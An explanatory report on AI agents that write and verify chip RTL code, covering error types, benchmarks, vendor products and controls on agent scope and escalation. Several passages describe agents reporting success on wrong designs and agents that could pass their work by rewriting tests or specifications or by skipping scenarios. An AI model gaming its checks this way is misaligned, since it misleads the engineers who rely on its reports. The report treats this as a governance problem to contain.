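# Governing AI-assisted chip design code and its verification: limits on use, traceability, independent checks and escalation

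## How is a digital chip designed and checked, and what do AI tools now do in that work?

A digital chip is an electronic circuit that stores and processes information as ones and zeros. Engineers describe the circuit in code rather than drawing it gate by gate. They use a language such as Verilog, SystemVerilog or VHDL, and software converts the code into a layout that a factory can make. The code describes registers, which hold values from one tick of the chip's clock to the next, and the logic that computes new values between ticks. Engineers call this level of description the register-transfer level, and they call the code RTL.

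Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can write RTL much as they write other code. In 2026 the three companies that dominate chip design software, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, brought out AI products that write RTL, test it and repair it over many steps. Unlike a software bug, which can be patched after release, a bug in a chip may force the company to make the chip again. An organisation that uses these tools therefore has to decide what they may do and what evidence it wants before it trusts the result.

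### From specification to tapeout

Chip design starts with a specification, which states what the chip must do, how it connects to its surroundings, how fast and small it must be, and how little power it must use. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) describes how the specification usually becomes an architecture, then register-transfer level (RTL) code, then a network of logic gates, and finally a physical layout on silicon. Engineers check the design at every stage, and a failed check can send them back to an earlier one.

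A first-in first-out buffer, or FIFO, is a small queue between two parts of a chip. A sender writes items in, and a receiver reads them out in the same order. In an invented example, a FIFO has eight slots, and in each clock cycle the sender may write one item and the receiver may read one. Its "almost full" output signal must be high whenever two or fewer slots are free and low at all other times. The signal must therefore be high when the buffer holds six, seven or eight items.

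The threshold matters because the sender cannot stop at once. If two more items are already on their way when the signal rises, two free slots are just enough to hold them. If the signal rises one item late, at seven, there is no slot for the second item and the chip loses data.

A designer might keep a running count of stored items and write the rule in one line of RTL: `assign almost_full = (count >= 6);`. If the designer types `>` instead of `>=`, the line is still legal code. The circuit works as long as the receiver keeps up, but it drops an item when the receiver falls behind.

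Verification is meant to catch such mistakes before manufacture by checking that a design does what its specification says. Most of it is simulation, in which a program runs the RTL as if it were a circuit. Engineers use a testbench, which is code that feeds inputs to the design and compares its outputs with the expected ones. A testbench for the FIFO would write and read items, keep its own count, and report an error whenever the count and the signal disagree. Engineers can script the inputs by hand or have the testbench generate them at random within set rules.

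Simulation tests only the inputs that someone runs. If the simulated receiver always reads promptly, the buffer never holds six items and the faulty line passes. Coverage measures how much of a design or its planned behaviours the tests have exercised, so a coverage report would show that no test reached a count of six. Even with full coverage, the tests can miss the fault, because a test can fill the buffer to six without checking the signal. Zheng and colleagues warn that no single metric can establish that verification is complete. Engineers can assess the tests more directly by copying a correct design, putting one deliberate error into the copy (such as `>` in place of `>=`), and seeing whether any test fails. They call the faulty copy a mutant.

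Formal verification starts with an assertion, a machine-checkable statement about how the design must behave. In this example, the assertion is that "almost full" is high exactly when the buffer holds six or more items. A simulator can check the assertion during a run, while a formal tool tries to prove mathematically that it holds for every possible input and state, within stated assumptions. If the assertion is false, the tool can produce a sequence of inputs that breaks it. If each of the buffer's eight slots holds 32 bits, the buffer has 2^256 possible contents, roughly 10^77, which is too many to simulate. A proof about the signal can ignore the contents and track only the number of items. That number ranges from zero to eight, and each cycle has four combinations of writing and reading, so there are 36 cases. Starting from an empty buffer, the proof only has to show that the count stays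 right in each case.

In real designs, the number of relevant states can exceed what a formal tool can handle, which is one reason simulation remains the dominant method. A proof can also mislead if the assertion it proves is wrong. Semiconductor Engineering's *Formal Verification First*, a sponsored article from Axiomise, argues that AI output always needs validation by deterministic engines, because a property either holds or does not. The same article concedes that specifications are often incomplete or ambiguous and that only engineers can define intent. Because Axiomise sells formal verification, these concessions deserve more weight than its praise for the method.

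Once the RTL is good enough, a synthesis tool converts it into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Equivalence checking then compares the netlist with the RTL to confirm that the two behave alike. In physical design, engineers and their tools place the gates on the chip, distribute the clock and route the wires. Other programs check that signals arrive on time, that the shapes in the layout meet the factory's rules and that the layout matches the netlist. Sign-off is the recorded decision that a design may pass to the next stage. After the last sign-off, the company sends the finished design to be manufactured, a step called tapeout. Engineers then test the actual chips.

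None of these steps checks whether the specification was right. The wrong symbol in the FIFO would pass through synthesis, equivalence checking and layout undetected, because each uses the RTL as its reference.

### What a late error costs

Before tapeout, an engineer can fix the FIFO bug with one edit and another run of the tests. Afterwards, fixing it can require a respin, in which the company manufactures the chip again with a corrected design and has to wait for the new chips. SemiWiki, reporting on an earlier industry survey, noted that respins are especially expensive for 3-nanometre designs and that logic or functional flaws accounted for about half of the failures.

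Most chip projects need a respin before production. The industry's most cited survey, from Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, defines first-silicon success as the share of projects whose first manufactured version needs no respin before production. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, by Harry Foster, the company's chief scientist for verification, puts that share at 5% in 2026, down from 14.4% in 2024. Both figures cover chips with fixed circuits (IC/ASIC) and exclude FPGAs, whose logic users can reprogram after manufacture. The *2026 Functional Verification Study* summary on Verification Academy, a training site that Siemens runs, lists 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on IC/ASIC projects, so 5% of that group would be 16 people.

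The longer-term decline in first-time silicon success is less certain. Foster's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, in Semiconductor Engineering, reports that the share of projects achieving it fell from about 30% to 24% and then to 14%. But the survey changed how it found participants between the last two figures. The Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* says the study recruited from industry lists until 2022 and has used a commercial sample provider since 2024, so part of the drop from 24% to 14% may reflect different respondents. The Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* for 2024 is inconsistent with that later account, because it says the sample came from acquired industry lists. The most reliable comparison available is between 2024 and 2026, when the share fell from about one project in seven to one in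 twenty.

Siemens sells verification tools, so a survey that shows verification in trouble may help its business. Foster nevertheless writes that the study does not establish that any single factor lowers first-silicon success, and he points to chips that now combine many processors, embedded software, and safety and security requirements. The Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how a chip can fail even when each block is correct, coverage is complete and the formal properties hold, because the fault lies in an interaction that no team owned or wrote down. For example, the FIFO could meet its specification while the sender, designed by another team, needs room for three items.

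Verification already takes more engineers than design. Zheng and colleagues cite the 2024 edition of the survey, in which the average IC/ASIC project had over 14 verification engineers at its peak and about 12 design engineers, who spent about half their time on verification. In the 2026 edition, verification took roughly half of project time, and most projects were behind schedule. This workload helps explain the vendors' interest in automating verification.

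### How an agent works

An agent is an AI system that plans several steps and runs tools itself. In chip design, these tools are mostly the simulators and formal provers that engineers already used, along with lint programs, which check code for suspicious constructs without running it. The tools are deterministic, so the same input and settings give the same result each time. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) finds that in all three vendors' products, a language model proposes something, an established tool checks it, and the agent uses the result to choose its next step.

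Synopsys (2026) described one such sequence in March. Its agents generate RTL from a specification, run lint checks, write testbenches for individual units, and run verification repeatedly until the design meets its targets. Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* sets out the detail the company had added by September on what happens after a failure. A root-cause agent reads the logs, groups the errors, forms a hypothesis, and inspects waveforms, which record how each signal changed over time, to confirm it. The system then rewrites the RTL locally to show the fix works, and lists the fixes it made.

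On the FIFO, the agent might first write `count > 6`. Its testbench fills the buffer, and the simulator reports that the signal is low at six items, where the testbench requires it to be high. The agent traces the signal to the faulty line, changes `>` to `>=` and reruns the simulation, which passes. An engineer could do the same, but might first have to wait for the run, find the failure among hundreds of others and work out which ones share a cause. According to Tom's Hardware, this sorting of failures was often the slowest part of the old process. Vendors claim the largest gains in this step.

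The engine's result applies only to the check it ran. Suppose the agent misreads "two or fewer slots free" as "fewer than two" and writes both the RTL and the testbench from that reading. Both then set the threshold at seven, so the simulation passes on the first attempt. More generally, Zheng and colleagues state that assertions, tests, repairs and even proofs may satisfy every available check without capturing what the designers intended.

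Many teams already use some form of AI in verification. The Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of the 604 participants in the 2026 survey had gone beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% said AI was broadly integrated across their verification work. The most common uses were debugging, generating tests and testbenches, and analysing coverage. The survey's definition of AI included older machine-learning and optimisation methods, so the 82.8% does not measure how many teams use agents built on language models. The survey's findings of wide AI use and few first-time successes also do not show how AI affects chip quality.

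### The products of 2026

Cadence launched its ChipStack AI Super Agent in February 2026 (Cadence, 2026). It writes designs and testbenches, creates test plans, manages regression runs (repeats of the whole test suite after a change), and finds and fixes bugs. Altera, Nvidia, Qualcomm and Tenstorrent were among the first companies to deploy or evaluate it. In April, Cadence added ViraStack for custom and analog circuits, InnoStack for physical implementation and sign-off, and AgentStack to coordinate the agents. At the Computex trade show in June, it announced a version of ChipStack that carries out whole design and verification workflows on its own, with early access planned for the second half of the year (Cadence, 2026). Cadence completed the range in July with another agent, AuraStack (Burke, 2026, *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*).

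Synopsys calls its agents AgentEngineer. After the March workflow, Synopsys (2026) demonstrated a verification agent in July, developed with Nvidia. The agent starts from a specification, a design and existing tests, and works through test planning, coverage and debugging. In September the company gathered its agents on a platform called Autopilot. They now cover verification, physical implementation, analog design, manufacturing and engineering simulation. Tom's Hardware reported that Synopsys had more than 50 customer engagements at that point and planned general availability for the end of 2026. Synopsys told the publication that people would still control the crucial approval checkpoints.

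Siemens (2026) announced the Questa One Agentic Toolkit in February, with five agents. One writes RTL. The Lint Agent and the CDC Agent look for faults in existing code; CDC stands for clock domain crossing, the passage of a signal between parts of a chip that run on different clocks. Both offer the designer either a fix or a waiver, which is a recorded decision to accept a warning. The other two draft verification plans and trace the causes of failures. Siemens describes engineers reviewing the output of each agent, and lets customers run the toolkit from general coding assistants such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. A separate Siemens product, the Fuse EDA AI agent, coordinates tools across the wider flow, from circuit design to final layout checks. ("EDA" is electronic design automation, the trade's name for chip design software.)

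### How much faster?

All the published speed figures come from the vendors or their customers, as Tom's Hardware points out. They also measure different things:

| Who reported it | Figure | What it measures | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence, February | Up to 10x | Productivity in coding, test planning, regression runs and debugging | Not stated |
| Altera, in the same Cadence release | About 10x in some areas | Verification effort | Not stated |
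| Tenstorrent, in the same Cadence release | Up to 4x | Verification time on three design blocks, over three months | Not stated |
| Cadence, June | Over 40x | One RTL validation loop at Nvidia; measurer not stated | A typical five-week loop |
| Synopsys, March | 2x, up to 5x in select cases | Productivity from specification to verified RTL | Traditional methods, four to six months for a team on a large chip |
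| Synopsys, July | Up to 50x, with 20% more coverage | Time to validated RTL | Verification workflows without AgentEngineer |
| Synopsys, July, via Tom's Hardware | 25% to 40% | Reduction in debug cycle time, early evaluations | Not stated |
| Fujitsu, September, via Tom's Hardware | 10% to 30% | Productivity in generating RTL code | Work by human experts |

The largest claims are Cadence's 40x and Synopsys's 50x. Cadence's figure appears in a sentence about what each Nvidia engineer "will" do with the agents, so it reads more as an expectation than a measurement. Synopsys gives the baseline for its figure in a one-line footnote and doesn't identify the design or its size. In September, Synopsys listed the 50x again among "demonstrated results by market leaders", although the company told Tom's Hardware that the number came from its own July work with Nvidia.

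Fujitsu's range is the only figure from a named customer in that September announcement. According to *AI-agentti vie suunnittelun RTL-tasolta valmiiksi piiriksi*, in the Finnish trade publication ETN, Fujitsu obtained it with the Verification AgentEngineer when producing RTL code. A 30% gain, or 1.3x, does not contradict "up to 50x", because the first describes code generation at a customer and the second is the best result of a vendor's verification demonstration. Fujitsu's figure is more useful to a manager planning a project, though it also lacks a published method. The Tenstorrent figure has some value too, since it at least comes with the number of blocks the company tried and for how long.

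A large speedup in one activity also produces a smaller speedup in the whole project. Suppose verification takes half of a project's time, as the 2026 survey suggests, and an agent makes all of it 50 times faster. If the two halves run one after the other, the project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/50 = 0.51 of its former time, which is a little under twice as fast. Any time engineers spend reviewing the agent's work reduces that gain.

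Speed is also the wrong measure for the FIFO. None of these figures measures how many faults remained in the finished code, and an agent that finishes in an hour has not saved five weeks if it chose the wrong threshold. Extra coverage does not show that the threshold is right either, since a test can exercise the almost-full condition and compare it with the wrong number.

### Four controls

An organisation can use four controls to keep the speed of AI tools while avoiding errors like the lost data item. Scope containment limits the files, tools and data an AI tool may access and the decisions it may make, so that an agent asked to repair the FIFO cannot rewrite the FIFO's specification instead. Provenance records who or what produced a piece of code, from which inputs, and who accepted it. Independence means that a check does not share a source of error with what it checks. The agent's testbench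 was not independent, because it repeated the misreading of "two or fewer". Escalation requires stronger evidence for a failed or doubtful result, or refers it to a person with authority to decide, before repeated attempts produce a pass that nobody understands.

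## What kinds of error does AI-written design code contain?

Much of the faulty RTL that language models write is legal code for the wrong circuit, like the FIFO line that raised "almost full" one item late. The cause of an error determines which check can find it. A lint program can spot an illegal assignment, but only someone who knows what the circuit is for can settle an ambiguous specification.

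### Where the errors come from

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) classified 306 faulty designs by hand in *Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code*. Five models had written the designs for VerilogEval, a benchmark of 156 short exercises in which a model writes one module from a description and a testbench checks the result. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 89 of them, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B 83, GPT-4 Turbo 65, and CodeV-R1, a small model trained on RTL, 52. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the newest of the five (December 2025), wrote 17.

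| Cause | Example | Faulty designs |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in knowledge of the language | Assigning to a wire where Verilog allows only a register | 41 or 47 across all five models |
| Gaps in knowledge of circuits | Mishandled resets, bit order or state machines | Over 40 each for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen, over 20 each for GPT-4 Turbo and CodeV-R1, 6 for DeepSeek |
| Misread diagrams and tables | Waveforms, state diagrams and Karnaugh maps (truth tables laid out as grids) | Over 20 for each of the four weaker models, 2 for DeepSeek |
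| Ambiguous descriptions | No statement of the starting value | Similar for every model |
| Overlooked details in long descriptions | Comparing a bit with its right neighbour instead of its left | A small share |

In the first row, the model interpreted the task correctly and could probably have solved it in Python. The paper reports 41 such designs in its text, but its table adds up to 47, so they make up about one in seven faulty designs. In nearly all the other faulty designs, the model misinterpreted what the circuit should do.

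DeepSeek's 17 failures suggest which causes of error are becoming less common. Two came from gaps in language knowledge, six from gaps in circuit knowledge and two from misread waveforms. The other seven involved ambiguous descriptions, overlooked details or causes that fit no category. Some of these seven may not be the model's fault. One exercise first specifies a circuit that detects any change in a signal, then one that detects only changes from 0 to 1. The model followed the second instruction and the reference design followed the first, so the model's code failed the testbench. An engineer could have asked which was meant before writing the code.

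*How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) classifies errors by the stage at which they appear. The team gave 17 models ten attempts at each VerilogEval exercise, without tools or feedback. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, passing 90.8% of attempts. Another 2.7% did not compile, 2.2% failed on exercises the model solved in another attempt, and the remaining 4.2% failed on exercises it never solved.

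Liu and colleagues call the exercises that a model never solves "unsolvable" and attribute them to gaps in what it learned in training. The label applies only to a single model working alone, since the 17 models together solved 150 of the 156 exercises, while none solved more than 148. Missing knowledge can also be supplied from outside the model. Zhang and colleagues raised DeepSeek's score to 98.1% with a library of circuit examples, clearer descriptions, diagrams converted into truth tables and repeated debugging.

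A model trained on RTL makes a different mix of errors. When CodeV's developers fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on hardware code, the share of attempts that failed to compile fell from 63.9% to 5.2%, according to figures from Liu and colleagues. The share that compiled but failed the tests rose from 24.1% to 28.5%. The fine-tuned model was far better overall, but a compiler would have caught only 15% of its faulty designs, compared with 73% of the original model's.

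### Code that compiles and is still wrong

A decimal counter should run from 0 to 9 and return to 0. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the model wrote `if (cnt >= 10) cnt <= 0;` where the correct test is `cnt == 9`. The line is legal because the four-bit register can hold 10, but the counter reaches 10 each time before returning to 0. Any test that runs for eleven cycles and checks each value will find the error.

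Bit widths cause subtler mistakes. Zhang and colleagues describe a circuit that should count how many of its three input bits are 1. The model began with `assign count1 = in[1:0];`, which copies the two lowest bits as a binary number instead of counting the ones in them. When those bits are `11`, the result is three instead of two, and when they are `10`, it is two instead of one. Only `00` and `01` happen to give the correct count.

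A reset error from the same study appears only when an input is 1 during reset and falls to 0 in the next cycle. The circuit should record each time an input falls from 1 to 0, so it stores the input's previous value for comparison. The model's code clears that stored value during reset, so the circuit compares 0 with 0 and misses the fall. A testbench that holds all inputs at 0 during reset, as many do, can't reveal the error.

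A circuit's output can also be correct but late. Kong, Abdelwahab and colleagues (2026), in *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs*, asked two models for a circuit that signals the end of each pulse. For the input 01010, the specification gives the output 00101. Both models' circuits signalled one cycle late, giving 00010. One circuit stored the output in a register, which added a cycle, and the other tied the output to the state that follows the pulse.

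Simulation can miss errors between clock domains. Suppose, in another invented version of the FIFO, that the sender and receiver run on different clocks and the sender directly reads a count that the receiver's clock updates. When the count goes from 7 to 8, its bits change from `0111` to `1000`. The four wires do not switch at the same instant, so the sender may read `0000` and treat a full buffer as empty. An ordinary RTL simulation switches all four bits together, so the test passes. Finding the error requires a program that checks the structure of the code for unsafe crossings between clock domains.

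Writing in VHDL rather than Verilog exposes some errors earlier, at compilation, because VHDL forbids implicit type conversions that Verilog allows. Even so, *VHDLSuite* (Shen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 206 VHDL problems and found that all seven wrote some designs that compiled but failed in simulation.

### From compiling to acceptable hardware

A useful design has to compile, behave correctly, go through synthesis and make acceptable hardware. Susan, Shivaranjani and colleagues (2026), in *GRADE-RTL*, measured these hurdles separately. They asked nine models for ten designs from OpenCores, a public collection of circuits, including an encryption block, a serial port and a small processor. Each model had up to three attempts per design, with a short diagnosis after a failure. Their results for the 90 combinations add up as follows:

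| Designs that passed this stage and all earlier ones | All nine models | Four general-purpose models | Five RTL-specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 90 | 40 | 50 |
| Has the right inputs and outputs | 63 | 40 | 23 |
| Compiles | 53 | 40 | 13 |
| Fits together as one circuit, so synthesis can start | 36 | 27 | 9 |
| Is complete, with no placeholders or unconnected outputs | 21 | 14 | 7 |
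| Behaves like the reference design | 17 | 14 | 3 |

Synthesis comes before correct behaviour in this sequence, and 19 of the 36 designs that were ready for synthesis were unfinished or wrong. Every design from the general-purpose models (Gemini, DeepSeek, GPT-5 and Claude) compiled. Those that failed did so because modules did not fit together or parts were missing, and every completed design matched the reference. VerilogEval's one-module exercises leave little room for such failures.

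GRADE-RTL synthesised a selection of the correct designs and compared them with the references, but it set no pass mark for acceptable hardware. Claude's PID controller, a feedback controller of the kind used with motors, took 5.7 times the area and three times the power of the reference. RTLCoder, a much smaller specialised model, produced a PID controller that was smaller than the reference. GPT-5's serial port needed about half the area of its reference. Correct behaviour is therefore a poor guide to area and power, which need their own check.

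The sample is small, with one sequence of attempts per combination, and the article does not give the versions of Gemini, DeepSeek or Claude. The public designs may have been in the models' training data, which would make the results look better. The study also counts a design as a mismatch if the equivalence checker runs out of time, which could make them look worse. The finding that compiling is weak evidence of correctness is more reliable than any ranking of the models.

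### Pass rates in 2026

The newest broad comparison comes from Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Micius-Flash*, a November report on their own engineering model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led on most of the RTL benchmarks below:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best other model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval v2 | 94.2% | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 89.7% |
| RTLLM v2.0 | 79.1% | Micius-Flash, 79.1% |
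| CVDP, static tasks | 65.8% | Tencent Hy3, 59.6% |
| ChipBench | 46.6% | Claude Sonnet 5, 57.0% |
| NotSoTiny | 18.8% | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 17.4% |

RTLLM has 50 tasks, which involve writing somewhat larger modules than VerilogEval's. CVDP has 783 problems, which include modifying existing code, debugging and writing tests. In earlier tests, GPT-4o scored 51.3% on the first version of VerilogEval.

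These scores come from the maker of a competing model, and the comparison omits newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. One score has independent support from *When to Test, Repair, or Regenerate* (Pan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which measured GPT-5.6 Sol at 81.3% on RTLLM. Another looks odd because Gao and colleagues give Claude Sonnet 5 only 66.3% on VerilogEval v2, while the results of Kong and colleagues imply about 85% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Test conditions can evidently affect scores more than the choice of model does.

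The benchmarks' tests are also unreliable. *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) planted faults in 46 of RTLLM's reference designs and ran the benchmark's testbenches on them. For 72% of the designs, the tests caught fewer than 95% of the faults. For three designs they caught none, and in two of those they missed even an inverted main output. A score of about 80% on RTLLM therefore probably counts some faulty designs as correct.

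Agents can score much higher when they have the right feedback. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (Yu, Deng and colleagues, June 2026) reported that an agent running GPT-5.3 reached 100% on VerilogEval, RTLLM, ChipBench and nine categories of CVDP, after one defective ChipBench task was excluded. The agent had passed 47.8% after its first round. In code completion, it started at 3.2% and needed 82 rounds to reach 100%. But it could run each benchmark's own pass-or-fail check after every change, and a team designing a new chip has no such check. Yu and colleagues say that the result does not mean that hardware design is solved.

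Pan and colleagues' system is closer to real work because it had to write its own tests from the specification. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on RTLLM from 81.3% to 86.7%, a useful gain that still left about one design in eight wrong.

Access to tools does not guarantee an improvement either. In *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (March 2026), Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde tested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on CVDP problems meant for agents. It solved 47.4% without tools, 42.4% with a basic set of tools, and 47.6% with stricter instructions on how to use them. In 50% to 96% of failures, depending on the model, the agent finished normally and submitted a wrong design, so the run appeared successful until another check found the error.

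### Security weaknesses in working code

A design can meet its full specification and still be open to attack. *HardSecBench* (Chen, Shuai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which software may write a setting once and then lock it. The model's code enforces the lock on ordinary writes but not on data that arrives by a second route, which other hardware uses to write to memory directly. The code passes the ordinary read and write tests, but an attacker can change the locked setting.

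Chen and colleagues tested 18 models on 924 tasks, 599 in Verilog and the rest in C for firmware, the software built into a device. They gave the models the functional requirements, withheld the security requirements and tested for both. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best on the first attempt, meeting 93.9% of the functional requirements but 42.5% of the security requirements. Feedback on functional faults raised these figures to 97.7% and 46.1%. On the Verilog tasks, the models met an average of 44.9% of the security requirements. Many failures involved timing, including in state machines and signals that cross between clocks.

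Real specifications often leave security requirements unstated, so it is reasonable to test whether models add protections that nobody requested. The study did not, however, compare the models with human engineers. A general reminder about security improved the code from several of the commercial models, and naming the type of weakness improved it more. Writing security requirements into the specification is therefore an easy first step, but it does not replace security tests.

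The exact percentages deserve some caution. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which ranked first, also generated the benchmark. The benchmark's tests caught an average of 70.2% of planted faults, so some insecure designs may have passed.

### What single-module benchmarks leave out

Most RTL work happens inside a large existing project. *HWE-Bench* (Cui, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 417 real bugs from six open-source hardware projects, giving them each bug report with the whole repository. The best agent in April, GPT-5.4 running in OpenAI's Codex, fixed 70.7%. It fixed 34 of 35 bugs in the CVA6 processor core but only 157 of 245 in OpenTitan, a security chip with many interacting blocks. Project size alone does not explain the difference, since the agent fixed only 62.5% of the bugs in Rocket Chip, the smallest project. Agents failed to find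 the fault, misunderstood how the hardware behaved, or changed the RTL without making matching changes to configuration and verification files.

It is harder to measure whether code follows a company's own rules, such as a required reset style, approved modules for clock crossings or fixed naming. HWE-Bench counts a bug as fixed when its test changes from fail to pass, so a patch could break all these rules and still count. The benchmark does show whether agents edit the same files as engineers. Of the files that GPT-5.4 changed, 62% were also changed in the engineers' own fix, compared with 93% for Claude Opus 4.6. Changes to other files may be legitimate, but they give reviewers more to read.

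Old circuits pose a further problem when their design files or documentation are missing. Gou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChiProgramBench*, tested an extreme case in November. Agents had to rebuild a hidden circuit from logic gates, and could send signals to its pins and read its outputs. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, made 432 attempts at 18 circuits. When the agents knew only the widths of most pins, 12.0% of attempts passed every test. When they also knew what the circuit and its pins were for, 14.8% did. The typical successful design used 22% more area and 52% more power than the reference. Another 16 submissions failed at least one test despite scoring above 99%.

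## Where in the design flow should an AI tool be allowed to act?

An organisation cannot rely on AI-written RTL being correct, but it can limit how far an error gets before a check or a person stops it. Scope containment does this by restricting which files the tool may write, which programs it may run, which data it may read and which decisions it may make.

The limits depend on one another. An agent allowed to write only to the FIFO's RTL file can still overwrite the testbench if it also has a command shell, because it can run any program from the shell. Even an agent that can read the testbench but not change it may write code that passes those tests but fails others.

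Decisions are easy to overlook because many look like ordinary work. Zheng and colleagues note that verification agents now choose which scenario to target, which tool output to inspect and when to revise the code. An agent that picks the FIFO's test scenarios also decides what goes untested, and it could leave out the nearly full buffer without breaking any rule about files or tools.

### Matching freedom to the cost of a mistake

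Architecture 2.0's *Feedback, Evidence, and Trust* (2026), a chapter of an online book from Harvard's engineering school, proposes that an AI tool's freedom should depend on what its mistakes would cost. The cost has three parts: how hard the action is to undo, how far an error could spread, and who bears the consequences. The chapter sets out five levels of commitment:

| Level | Example actions | What the action requires | Freedom for the AI tool |
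|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Suggest ideas and configurations | Basic validity checks and a record of origin | Broad |
| Experimental | Run batches of simulations, pick candidates for closer study | Software versions, a baseline, rejected candidates, uncertainty | Automation with review |
| Implementation | Change RTL, tests or tool constraints | Tool checks, regression tests, evidence from synthesis or integration | Bounded automation, with checks that can reject the result |
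| Integration | Change an interface between subsystems | Checks across several tools, compatibility, security, explicit escalation | Advice only, or action after human approval |
| Irreversible | Commit to sign-off or to the masks used in manufacture | Independent evidence, an audit trail, an authority that can reject | An accountable person decides |

Changing `>` to `>=` in the FIFO is an implementation action. Redefining "almost full" as three free slots instead of two, because another team's sender needs the room, is an equally short edit, but it changes an agreement between two blocks. It is therefore an integration action and needs a person's approval.

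Architecture 2.0 also gives a rule for when an action may go ahead. The candidate must not break any declared interface or contract. Its evidence E must reach the threshold for that level (E ≥ τ), and the remaining risk ρ must stay within the maximum the organisation accepts at that level (ρ ≤ ρ_max). In practice, E and ρ are checklists rather than numbers, and the thresholds are matters of judgement. If a change to the RTL arrives without synthesis results, it drops back to the experimental level until someone supplies them. The organisation must also specify in advance which events force escalation.

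The scheme is based on argument and examples, not on measurements from chip projects. It also puts changes to RTL and changes to tests on the same level, which is a weakness when an agent makes the changes. The two may be equally easy to undo, but one faulty test can let many faulty designs pass. An agent that repairs RTL should therefore have less freedom to change the tests than to change the code.

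Where an AI tool should be allowed to act also depends on how quickly its work can be checked. Tom's Hardware reports that the largest gains vendors claim are in writing and verifying RTL, where a simulator quickly returns a pass or a fail. An agent can try fifty versions of the FIFO in an afternoon and discard forty-nine. In physical design, Rob Knoth of Cadence told the publication, some tools run for days or weeks. The results there are often trade-offs between speed, power and area. An engineer therefore has more reason to approve each physical design experiment before it starts.

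### What the vendors mean by autonomy

Cadence and Synopsys grade their products on scales that end at Level 5, while Siemens doesn't use numbered levels. Cadence's scale runs from optimisation through conversation, complex reasoning and agentic workflows to full autonomy, where an agent takes a design from specification to verification "with minimal human intervention". Knoth called the June demonstration "bounded Level 5 in one domain" and put most of the company's agent technology at an advanced Level 4. Synopsys' scale runs from one agent working on one design step to agents that make decisions on their own. Synopsys rated its March workflow at Level 4 and now claims Level 5 capabilities for its long-running agents.

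No common standard defines these levels, and Tom's Hardware describes the ladders as marketing scaffolding around much the same loop of proposal and check. The ladders also rate autonomy, which is different from the commitment levels. An agent that runs a thousand simulations unattended overnight might earn a high autonomy level while doing only exploratory work. A ten-line script that approved tapeouts would be far more dangerous, yet it would rank low on either ladder.

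Synopsys and Siemens both say that people still give the important approvals. In July, Synopsys advertised a "fully autonomous, long-running orchestrator agent" for verification, but it also says engineers must always be in the loop. These statements are compatible if the agent works alone between checkpoints and an engineer decides at each one. Siemens gives agents less autonomy. In Verification Academy's *Human-Centered Agentic AI Workflows for RTL Verification*, agents propose actions, carry out bounded tasks and summarise the outcome, while the engineer keeps the authority to decide.

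A customer still needs to know whether the software enforces these promises. EE World's *AI agents automate silicon-to-systems engineering workflows* lists governance and secure access controls among the features of Synopsys' agents. The customer could ask whether those controls can stop an agent from recording a waiver or only display a warning.

Some vendors make promises that a customer can test. WFTV's *AI agents take on coordination work in chip development* describes Tymeline, a start-up in Austin whose agents track schedules and commitments while engineers design the chip. A customer first lets an agent observe, then diagnose problems, recommend changes and finally act within approved limits. A designated person must approve each extension of the agent's authority. Tymeline says its agents cannot approve a tapeout gate, sign off customer qualification, authorise another manufacturing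 round or move people between teams. These are the company's own claims, but a customer can check them by instructing an agent to take each forbidden action, whereas a label such as "Level 5" cannot be tested this way.

### Controlling which tools an agent can run

A language model produces only text, so it cannot run a simulator itself. *Agentic AI For RTL Signoff*, a Siemens conference presentation (Shoham, 2026), explains that the model writes a request, and the program around it runs the tool and puts the result in the next prompt. An organisation can place its controls in that program, which can refuse a forbidden request however the model words it.

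The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives such requests a common format. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and it is now an open project under the Linux Foundation. An MCP server lists the tools an agent may request, such as one that compiles a design, and the read-only data it may see, called resources. For the FIFO, the server could provide the specification as a resource and simulation as a tool, with no tool that writes to the specification. Shoham warns that too many tool descriptions can confuse a model, so a short list may improve the agent's work as well as limit what it can do.

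Labelling a file as a read-only resource in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) protects it only if no other tool can write to it. MCP also leaves the organisation to set the permissions. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys 115 agent systems for chip design and the standards available to connect them. It concludes that general protocols such as MCP do not record the policies attached to design kits and licensed circuit blocks, or the evidence for accepting a result. Its proposed remedy includes a layer of rules for authorisation, disclosure, retention and audit.

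An organisation can also keep the agent and the design tools on separate systems. *RTL-BenchMT* (2026) describes an agent that corrects faulty benchmark tasks. The commercial design tools run in a container, an isolated software environment, on a licence server. The agent evaluates a design through five fixed calls: connect, upload files, compile, simulate and download results. *MCP4EDA* (2025) uses a separate client program for each category of tool, mainly so that a failure in one does not spread to the rest.

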